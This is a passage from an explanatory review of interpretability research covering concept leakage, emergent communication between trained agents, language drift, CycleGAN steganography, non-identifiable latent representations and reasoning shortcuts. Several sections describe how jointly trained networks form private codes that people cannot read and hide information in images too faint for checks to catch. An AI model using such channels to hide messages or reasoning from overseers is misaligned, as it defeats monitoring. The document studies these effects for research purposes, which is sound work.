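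The last row is based on the head's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also among the independent model's five, even though the hybrid's head had 522 inputs. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.01. The hybrid's accuracy, averaged over the range from no corrections to all of them, was also higher than the independent model's, partly because it started higher. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

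### What the example leaves open

These results are good evidence that a leaking model can be accurate and still respond to corrections, so leakage does not always prevent useful interventions. The overlap test can also distinguish between models, since the hybrid trained without the intervention loss did much worse on it.

The overlap is weaker evidence of how the head uses the unnamed units. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but unnamed units have no fixed range, so a unit with a value of 20 and a weight of 0.2 adds 4 to a species' score, while a concept with a weight of 2 adds at most 2. Hundreds of small contributions can also add up without any of them reaching the top five. The head must get substantial information from the unnamed units, because the model performs better with them than the correct concepts alone would allow.

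The example is also weaker evidence that leakage is necessary than it appears. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments, which chose 22 bird concepts by the same procedure, a head given the true concept values was right 84.9% of the time. Each species has one fixed list of values, so the 22 concepts must produce about 170 different lists for the 200 species. If the species are equally common, knowing the list leaves less than 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the species.

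Most of the independent model's errors therefore come from mispredicted concepts rather than missing ones. Distinguishing species that share a list would add at most about 15 points, but the hybrid gained almost 26, so the unnamed units probably also supply evidence about the species that correct concepts would have given. The animal data are better evidence that some leakage is necessary, because the nine concepts allow only about 76% accuracy even when every value is right.

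Both conditions concern only information about the answer, so the unnamed units could also encode the background or the camera angle and still satisfy them, provided these carried no information about the species. The units' 500 numbers of 32 bits each can hold 16,000 bits, while the true concepts leave less than one bit about the species unexplained. Neither the intervention tests nor the weights show how the rest of that capacity is used. This matters more if another module also receives the layer's values.

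Espinosa Zarlenga replies to worries about interpretability that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. It is true that 22 attributes can't account for every difference between bird species. But they do account for the independent model's answer, because its head receives nothing else and a person could recompute the result from the list. In the hybrid, two photographs with identical concept values can get different answers, and no named concept explains why.

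Parisini and colleagues describe a case where this difference could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover. If the model encodes signs of spread in its concept values, a clinician can't see what drove the recommendation, and correcting "tumour grade" may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. An explicit set of unnamed units would at least make it clear that the recommendation doesn't depend on the concepts alone.

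A designer who needs the extra accuracy can still restrict the unnamed part. Marcou and colleagues' model reached 68.2% accuracy on the bird dataset with 20 binary units, which hold at most 20 bits per draw, although averaging over many draws reveals more. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid reached 73.3% with 500 real-valued units. The experiments differ in other ways, so the five-point gap does not isolate the effect of the extra capacity, but it suggests that a small channel may provide much of the benefit.

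## Messages between agents trained together

In the bottleneck models described so far, a concept loss ties each score to a named attribute, even if only loosely. Research on emergent communication uses no such loss. Researchers connect two networks, called agents, through a narrow channel, train both to succeed at a task, and then try to work out what the messages mean. Training often produces a code that works well for the two networks but that people can't read.

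### Why reward does not fix meaning

The basic set-up is the signalling game, which David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes something that the receiver cannot see and chooses one message from a fixed set. The receiver gets the message and chooses an action. Both get the same reward, which depends on whether the action suits what the sender observed.

Suppose the sender sees a circle, a square or a star, and the receiver has to name the shape. Training might settle on A for circle, B for square and C for star. If both agents swapped A and B, every round would end exactly as before. This holds for any signalling game. If the sender chooses message m with probability s(m|x) after observing x, and the receiver chooses action a with probability r(a|m), the expected reward is

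Σ p(x) · s(m|x) · r(a|m) · R(x,a),

summed over all observations, messages and actions. The reward R(x,a) does not depend on m, so relabelling the messages in the same way for both agents only changes the order of the terms.

Three shapes and three messages allow six perfect codes. Ten shapes and ten messages allow 3.6 million, and ten shapes and 100 messages allow about 6 × 10¹⁹. All of these codes earn the same reward, so accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, determine which one appears.

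A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with λ set to 0 is also a signalling game, with the encoder as sender and the head as receiver. Only the concept loss, which λ weights, favours the code that people expect. Most signalling experiments differ in using discrete symbols, and the sender usually learns by reinforcement instead of through a gradient from the receiver. The sender samples messages at random, and training makes the messages that led to a reward more likely.

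### Large vocabularies

Several early papers on these games reported codes that people could read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) investigated what such codes depend on. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. An answerer sees one object. A questioner cannot see it but is assigned two attributes to find, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values, and both agents get a reward of 1 if both are right and −10 otherwise.

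The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of questions answered with both values correct. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

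When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both stood for a red filled triangle. The agents had in effect learned a codebook, which had no entries for new objects. A pair of symbols has 4,096 possible values, so it can carry 12 bits, while the two attribute values that the questioner needs take only 4 bits.

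After training, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer's two symbols together identified one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so its second symbol meant nothing without the first. The agents did not learn the readable code that the sizes in the second row seem to suit, with one question symbol per attribute and one answer symbol per value.

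For the third row, the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so it could not treat the two rounds differently. This produced a compositional code, in which each symbol contributes its own part of the meaning. The questioner sent Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. An answer of 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X.

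The researchers changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the table cannot show how much each contributed, though both probably matter. Four symbols over two rounds give 16 messages, exactly enough for the 16 pairs of values, but an answerer with a memory could still have matched them to the pairs in any way. The test is also small. If it used 13 objects and all six tasks, it had 78 questions, and the percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 right answers.

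All three pairs of agents scored 100% on the training objects, so the training reward was the same for the compositional code and the codebook. Even the compositional code had to be decoded, since nothing about the symbol Y suggests shape. Kottur and colleagues could decode it because they knew every object and task.

### Agents that succeed on noise

Photographs have no fixed list of attributes, so it is harder to tell what a symbol stands for. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated an earlier experiment in which the sender and receiver see the same two photographs, each from a different one of 463 categories such as "beaver". One photograph is the target. The sender picks one of 100 symbols, and the receiver, which sees the photographs in random order, tries to choose the target. Both get a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly. In a harder version, the receiver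 sees different photographs from the same two categories, so the details of any one photograph should be less useful.

The agents received the output of a network that had already learned to recognise image categories, rather than raw pixels, so a code based on categories should have been easy to learn. To see whether one had formed, the researchers measured how similar each agent's internal values were for every pair of images, then compared these lists of similarities between networks. In the same-photograph game, the sender's and receiver's lists had a correlation of 0.98, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the list for the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender.

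The researchers then replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents from the same-photograph game still found the target 95% of the time, and those from the harder game 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The noise contained no objects, so the symbols cannot have depended on recognising them. In more than 99% of 1,000 noise pairs, swapping the target also changed the sender's most likely symbol. The agents therefore seem to compare the two inputs on some low-level property, so that a symbol means something like "the one with more of this".

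A code like that is enough because choosing between two images takes only one bit. Such a code still emerged in the harder game, but only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, compared with 96 in the easier game.

Giving the receiver more images to choose from makes the task harder but doesn't require the agents to use categories. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the receiver chooses from 128 images, which takes up to 7 bits. The paper notes that agents could play such games by turning low-level image content, perhaps even pixels, into a hash, a short code that usually differs between images. Mahinpei and colleagues' random cuts through pixel space work similarly. High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that the symbols stand for what a person sees in them.

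### Long messages

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) studies how much of a channel agents use. A sender receives one of 1,000 abstract inputs and writes a message of up to 30 symbols, including an end marker, and a receiver has to identify the input from the message. The inputs vary in frequency like words in a language, with the most common appearing 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often.

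With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the agents' messages averaged 29.4 symbols. The shortest possible code would average 2.3, and the 1,000 most common English words average 3.7 letters when weighted by frequency. The agents also used the longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas in human languages more common words tend to be shorter.

The receiver seems to be responsible for the long messages. Even untrained receiver networks responded more distinctly to the trained senders' long messages than to shorter codes. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and nothing penalized the sender for using them. When the researchers penalized length, the average message fell to 7.2 symbols. However, fewer runs learned to communicate with the penalty, and none did when it was very strong.

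These long messages contain no hidden information, because the sender knows only which input it received. The input has an entropy of about 7.5 bits, so a message cannot carry more than that. However, the channel can hold about 153 bits, and a sender that observed more could use the spare capacity. That capacity may also be difficult to remove. Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents needed far more possible messages than inputs to learn reliably, so agents may fail to learn if the channel is cut down to what the task requires.

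### Messages that do not influence the receiver

A message can also carry information that the other agent does not use. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's payoff depends on both agents' actions. In every round, both agents saw a new random table of payoffs, sent each other one symbol and then acted at the same time. Their payoffs differed, so their interests were only partly aligned.

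Speaker consistency, a common measure in this field, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In the trained agents it was well above 0, as if they were announcing their moves. The researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. Speaker consistency hardly changed, even though the messages could not have influenced the other agent. The table gives speaker consistency for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

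| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced with random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The correlation between messages and actions came from the architecture. One set of hidden layers fed both the action output and the message output, and training made these layers separate the inputs by the action to take. Any message computed from these layers therefore varied with the action, even if the weights of the message output were untrained.

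Lowe and colleagues measured the messages' influence directly by changing a message and recording how far the other agent's choice of action shifted. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, the effect was within 2% of the lowest possible value. Each agent could already predict the other's move from the payoff table, so the messages were redundant.

As in the concept-whitening experiment, measuring the information in a channel does not show whether the receiver uses that information. A third module that read the messages could still learn what the sender was about to do, even though the sender got no reward for revealing it.

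A drop in reward when the channel is switched off does not reliably show that the agents were using the messages. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the missing messages contained nothing useful. Good performance with the channel on is not reliable evidence of use either. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, describes agents with large networks that memorised their environment and solved the task without using the language.

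### Language drift

Reward can leave the meaning of messages open, so researchers have trained agents on human language before giving them a joint task, so that their messages start out with a meaning. The task reward then tends to change how the agents use words, which researchers call language drift. In an early example, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained agents on human negotiations and then on the outcomes of their own negotiations. This made them better negotiators, but *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) reports that their messages quickly diverged from human language.

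Lee and colleagues measured drift in a translation game. One network, the sender, translates a French sentence into English, and a second network, the receiver, translates that English message into German. Both networks had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together on image captions, rewarding the sender when the receiver gave a high probability to the correct German. They limited the length of the English message because the sender otherwise kept repeating the same word fragment.

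The table uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, so higher is better. The language model, trained on a general text collection, scores how plausible a sentence is as English. The image check rewards English that matches the photograph the caption describes.

| Training | English message | German output |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
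| Both, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, plus image check | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, plus language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, plus language model and image check | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| One network, French straight to German | – | 30.7 |

When the agents were trained with only the task reward, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message left out "man" and ended with "table" six times in a row, but the receiver still wrote "mann" in German. One sender also came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human translation contained "child", although "punk" never meant "child" in any of the training data.

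Freezing the sender prevents drift but gives up some of the German score. Adding the language model to the reward recovers much of the English and also improves the German, so readability and performance did not conflict here. But the language model checks only whether a message sounds like English. In an illustration by Lee and colleagues, a fluent sentence about democracy could stand for two elephants and a lion. With the language model alone, the sender overused quotation marks and left "black" out of the jacket caption. It still swapped in some words like "punk", but fewer than before.

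The image check constrains what the words refer to, and the researchers found no swapped words when they used it together with the language model. The check requires a matching photograph for each sentence, and most tasks do not have such photographs.

Other remedies mix the task with human data. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) combined a signalling game with ordinary training on image captions, but word meanings still shifted, according to Sullivan and Koller (2026) in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts from a model trained on human data and alternates between optimising for the task and imitation. It reports better results than standard baselines on both the task and the structure of the language.

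Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, examined the drawbacks of two remedies for language drift. Models trained on the task and on human data at the same time collapsed late in training. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but the resulting model assigned lower probability to human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017), a study of agents that talk about objects in images, changed the reward to make the dialogue easier to interpret but still reported drift as its main problem.

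### Language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents have mixed results, and several prompt the models instead of training them together. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompted vision-language models, which process both images and text, to develop a vocabulary for describing a set of images. The resulting language variants could be more efficient than ordinary language. Models with similar architectures and training could also independently develop codes that outside observers found hard to interpret. This suggests that similar training can partly replace joint training, much as the heads of separately trained concept models could use each other's scores.

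*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes two studies that suggest such codes do not form automatically. In one, pretrained vision-language models developed shared conventions with a partner only after the researchers trained them for both successful communication and short messages. In the other, neither pairs of AI systems nor pairs of a person and an AI system developed conventions, and the AI pairs became less accurate over the rounds.

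Drift also occurs in the reasoning a single model writes before it answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the final answer puts no upper limit on this drift, whereas supervised training does. Research on communication between agents is still early. *GlossoGen* (2026), which studies emergent language among language-model agents, cites research by Pandey and colleagues (2026) on how models' vocabulary changes in game-theoretic settings.

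### Hidden detail in generated maps

Two networks can also develop a private code when their messages are pictures that look normal. CycleGAN converts between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without training on matched examples. It trains one network to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Two more networks, the discriminators, score how real the generated images look. A cycle loss penalizes any difference between the original photograph and the one produced by converting it to a map and back.

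A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to restore the photograph it was made from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the networks restored the photograph anyway. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof was plain grey in the map. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked uniform.

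The researchers then tried to disrupt this signal. Adding fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information was not in the parts of the map that a person reads. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, so if each can stay the same or move by one level in either direction, the image can hold more than 311,000 hidden bits.

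The code had some structure. When Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph, the map changed slightly, even far from the tree's location. Adding the changes for two trees in different places to the map produced a photograph with both trees. But adding one of these changes to a different map did not always produce a tree.

Both networks contributed to the code. The researchers could make the second network output a photograph of their choice by adding a faint change to almost any map, and the change needed shrank as training continued. The second network was therefore becoming more sensitive to faint signals while the first was learning to produce them.

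Chu and colleagues suggest adding an image channel to the map for the missing information, so that the networks are less likely to hide it in the visible channels. They had not yet tested this. It may not work, since the labelled units still leaked when Mahinpei and colleagues added an extra unit.

### Conditions for private codes

In these experiments, agents tend to develop private codes when the sender and receiver are trained on a single objective, when the channel can carry more information than the task needs, and when training does not penalise messages that an outside reader would misunderstand.

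The evidence for joint training is the most direct. In the translation game, freezing the sender kept the English unchanged while the receiver improved. In Lowe and colleagues' games, agents whose interests only partly coincided sent messages that had almost no influence. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, notes that meaningful communication may emerge in cooperative settings but not in fully competitive ones. But joint training isn't necessary if prompted models with similar training can develop a code without it.

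In most of these experiments, the messages could carry more bits than the task needed. The table compares the bits needed with the bits available, calculated from each experiment's design.

| Experiment | Needed | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Kottur and colleagues, 64 answer symbols | 4 | 12 |
| Kottur and colleagues, 12 answer symbols | 4 | 7.2 |
| Kottur and colleagues, 4 answer symbols | 4 | 4 |
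| Bouchacourt and Baroni, 100 symbols | 1 | 6.6 |
| Chaabouni and colleagues, 40 symbols | 7.5 | 153 |

These patterns don't require spare capacity either. Bouchacourt and Baroni saw them with a vocabulary of only two symbols, and symbols can be relabelled in a vocabulary of any size. A narrow channel limits how much other information can pass through, but it doesn't make the symbols mean what a person expects.

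An outside check on the messages constrains only the properties it tests. CycleGAN's discriminators tested whether a map looked real, so training favoured a code too faint to spoil the map's appearance. A language model tests fluency, and a length penalty tests only length. The image check in the translation game came closest to testing meaning, because the photograph shows what the sentence is supposed to describe. Even with that check and a language model, the BLEU score of the English stayed about 1 to 3.5 points below its level before joint training, depending on the language model's training text.

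## Why naming a latent dimension does not fix its content

Two agents in a signalling game can swap two symbols without changing their reward. Networks that compress their inputs into a few real numbers, called latent dimensions, can swap these numbers and also blend them together. A representation is disentangled if each latent dimension tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as the size or brightness of the object in a picture. A person could then name the dimensions and read them like a list of concepts.

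Researchers hoped to get such representations from unlabelled data, mostly with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension, and its decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample from the distributions these define. A penalty pulls the distributions toward a prior, usually independent standard Gaussians.

### Two models that produce the same data

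Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent standard Gaussian variables, size z₁ and brightness z₂. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For rotated Gaussians, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A second program could sample u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and draw the picture as before. Both programs produce every picture with the same probability, so it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data, however much there is, which program produced it.

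The variables still mean different things. In the second program, making an object brighter changes both numbers. The name "size" would be only partly right for u₂. The sign of u₂ matches the sign of z₁ 75% of the time, but u₂ holds half a bit of information about brightness as well as half a bit about size.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations make every new variable depend on every old one while leaving the joint distribution unchanged. A method that learns only from the pictures cannot distinguish the original variables from the mixed ones, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

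The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one. It converts each variable to its percentile, converts the percentile to a Gaussian value, rotates, and then reverses the first two steps. Rotating two uniform variables directly would not work, because the corners of the square would move. For two variables that are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91) after a 45-degree rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.82).

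The result has a precursor in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear, ICA can recover non-Gaussian sources up to their order and scale. With Gaussian sources, a rotation also remains undetermined (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than order and scale.

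*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes how, for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, one such function is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. If independence were the only test, any observed variable would therefore count as a recovered source, even if it were a mixture.

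### Whether methods succeed anyway

The theorem covers arbitrary models, but real data could have structure that a well-chosen method exploits. Locatello and colleagues tested whether current methods do this. They trained 12,600 models, using six variants of the VAE on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. All had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. They used six metrics to measure how well each model separated the known factors.

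On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. On a set of car images, a good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good setting.

This matters because a designer has no clear way to recognise the good runs. Computing the metrics requires the true factors, and quantities that don't require them, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. The researchers also tried reusing the setting that had scored best in one run. With a new seed but the same metric and dataset, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. When both the metric and the dataset could change, this fell to 54.9%.

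The penalties mostly succeeded in making the sampled latent values uncorrelated. But an interface would pass on the means, which researchers usually use as the representation. In most methods, the dependence between the means grew as the penalty became stronger. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

### What extra information can fix

A model is identifiable if only one set of latent variables fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) obtain identifiability from an auxiliary variable observed alongside each input, such as a class label or time index. They assume that the latent variables are independent within each class or time period, while their distributions change from one to the next.

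The rotated Gaussians show why this helps. Suppose that in one class of pictures the variance of size is 4 instead of 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in that class is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The rotated model violates the assumption of independence within classes, so it is ruled out. If the class changed only the average size, u₁ and u₂ would stay independent in every class and the rotation would remain possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, the mixing cannot be undone.

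Their theorem requires the auxiliary variable to take at least nk + 1 values that affect the distributions in sufficiently different ways, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of changing parameters each one has. For ten latent variables whose means and variances both change, that is 21 values. The decoder must also map different latent values to different outputs. Under these and some technical conditions, a model that fits the data perfectly recovers the true variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The original paper extended the result to discrete data, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

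In a test on artificial time series with five sources, the average correlation between true and recovered sources was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentangling variants failed to recover the sources. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained. That remainder could be noise, a nonlinear relationship or information about another source, and the correlation does not show which.

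Pairs of examples can also help. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share the values of some factors and differ in others. The learner generally isn't told which factors differ or how many. Suppose two pictures differ only in brightness. In the separated model, one number changes between them, but in the rotated model both do. A learner that looks for a representation in which the shared factors stay fixed therefore favors the separated model. If size and brightness always changed together, however, no pair would separate them.

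Researchers can also restrict the decoder instead of adding data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that small changes in different latent variables move the output in perpendicular directions. If the latent variables are also independent, this assumption makes them identifiable without labels, but only for data whose real source satisfies it.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. A label for "large" rules out u₂ as the size dimension, because u₂ would give the wrong answer for a quarter of the pictures. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) proves that if every concept is labelled for every possible combination of concept values, only the correct mapping from true to predicted concepts minimises the concept loss. Collecting that many labels is expensive, and the guarantee covers only which concept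 value the network predicts, so the score may still contain other information.

### Predicting a concept and holding only that concept

A dimension z predicts a yes/no concept c if H(c|z) is close to 0, meaning that z almost determines c. It holds only that concept if I(z;x|c) is 0, meaning that z gives no information about the input x beyond c. Concept loss rewards a low H(c|z) but doesn't measure I(z;x|c).

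Suppose an encoder gives large objects a logit of 10 to 20 and small ones a logit of −10 to −20, and uses the position within each range to record brightness. Labelling more pictures would not remove the brightness information, because the encoder already gets every label right and the concept loss is almost 0. Removing it requires a separate penalty on the information in the logit, or a limit on the channel's capacity.

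*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) makes a related distinction for generative models. It divides disentanglement into consistency, where a factor stays the same as long as its own latent variable does, and restrictiveness, where changing that latent variable changes no other factor.

The metrics in Locatello and colleagues' experiment also differ in whether they measure if each dimension holds only one factor. The Mutual Information Gap compares, for each factor, the dimension that holds the most information about it with the runner-up. If one dimension held both size and brightness and the others held neither, the gaps for both factors would be large. Modularity scores whether each dimension depends on at most one factor, and it was the only one of the six metrics that did not correlate with the rest. Both metrics sort each dimension's values into 20 bins, so they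 can register at most 4.3 bits per dimension, and they consider only the factors on the list.

Under the identifiability theorem for auxiliary variables, each recovered variable is a function of a single true one, which is a stronger guarantee than concept labels provide. This guarantee depends on the assumption that the model's latent variables and noise account for everything in the data. A concept layer that covers only part of what a photograph shows does not meet that assumption.

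### Reasoning shortcuts

In the logit example the name was right, but a network can also satisfy every training constraint with concepts that mean something other than their names. This occurs in neurosymbolic models, where a neural network predicts concepts, and a logical rule, usually written in advance, computes the answer from them. The training data normally include labels only for the answers. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

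In one example, a car must stop when there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. If an ambulance then reuses the same concepts with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it may drive into people.

For a given rule β, they count the shortcuts by counting the maps α from true to predicted concepts for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

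for every combination g of true concepts in the training data. One of these maps is the correct one, and the rest are shortcuts. Take three yes/no concepts and a rule that outputs whether an odd number of them are true. Each of the eight combinations can turn into any of the four with the same parity, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 maps and 65,535 shortcuts, even when the training data contain every combination. All 30 near-optimal runs of each of three neurosymbolic methods learned a shortcut on this task.

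Such shortcuts need no spare capacity. One of them sends every odd combination to "no, no, yes" and every even one to "no, no, no", so a layer with room for 3 bits carries only 1. Interventions would not expose this shortcut either, because the rule is correct and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones always gives the right answer. Only a comparison with concept labels would show that the first two concepts never change.

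Restricting how the network reads its inputs was more effective. On a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of near-optimal runs learned a shortcut, depending on the method, even though the data included every pair. When the network had to predict each digit separately, none of them did. Only two zeros add up to 0, so the network then has to read 0 correctly. The pair of 0 and 1 then fixes its reading of 1, and so on up to 9.

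Removing some of the pairs breaks this chain. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contain 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. If a 4 appears only beside an 8, reading them as 5 and 7 still gives the correct sum, 12. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a network reads every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2. One of Marconato and colleagues' methods reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits.

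A second task with the same concepts can rule out many shortcuts. For example, 8 and 2 have the same sum as 6 and 4 but a different product, and a sum and a product together determine two numbers up to their order. The researchers trained models on a few pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, in percent.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
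|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

On real driving scenes with 21 yes/no concepts, the same problem appears in a milder form. DeepProbLog, which uses probabilistic logic to apply its rule to the predicted concepts, scored 71.4% on the car's actions and 39.4% on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. The labels for some concepts were poor, which limited how much they could help.

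Later methods need fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares inputs with stored examples of each concept and reports that one labelled example per concept raised the F1 score for the digits on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4% to 96%. The method's theory assumes that inputs with the same concept cluster in the network's internal values, an assumption that is easier to satisfy for digits than for wing patterns.

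*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that when the data cannot distinguish between several readings, a model should spread its probability evenly over them. Models that predict each concept independently instead commit to one reading with no evidence for it. A neurosymbolic model's confident "red light" prediction is therefore not evidence that the network can distinguish red lights from pedestrians.

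### When the head learns too

A concept bottleneck model learns its head as well as its encoder, which allows more shortcuts than learning the encoder alone. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call these joint reasoning shortcuts. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, with a restricted range of digits, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model must learn it.

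In one version of this task, the training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then reduce each digit to its parity and learn to subtract the second parity from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair and the wrong answer for every missing one. The table shows F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model on the kinds of pairs it trained on and on the missing kind. Rule labels are examples that train the head on true concepts.

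| Concept labels | Rule labels | Trained pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling all the concepts was not enough, because the head could still learn the wrong rule. Only models with both kinds of labels handled the missing pairs. Even in those models, the head had an F1 score of only 0.69 on the missing pairs in a separate test where it was given the true concepts, with a large spread between runs.

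Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears under certain conditions. They assume that the input determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the head gains nothing by spreading probability over several concept combinations. If the task also allows no shortcut that sends each true combination to one fixed combination, then every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, up to reordering and renaming. The sum of two digits is such a task, and most of the models they tested on it learned good concepts. None of the models learned good concepts on the odd-or-even task or on a set of computer-generated scenes. Standard remedies, such as asking the model to reconstruct its input, helped little or not at all.

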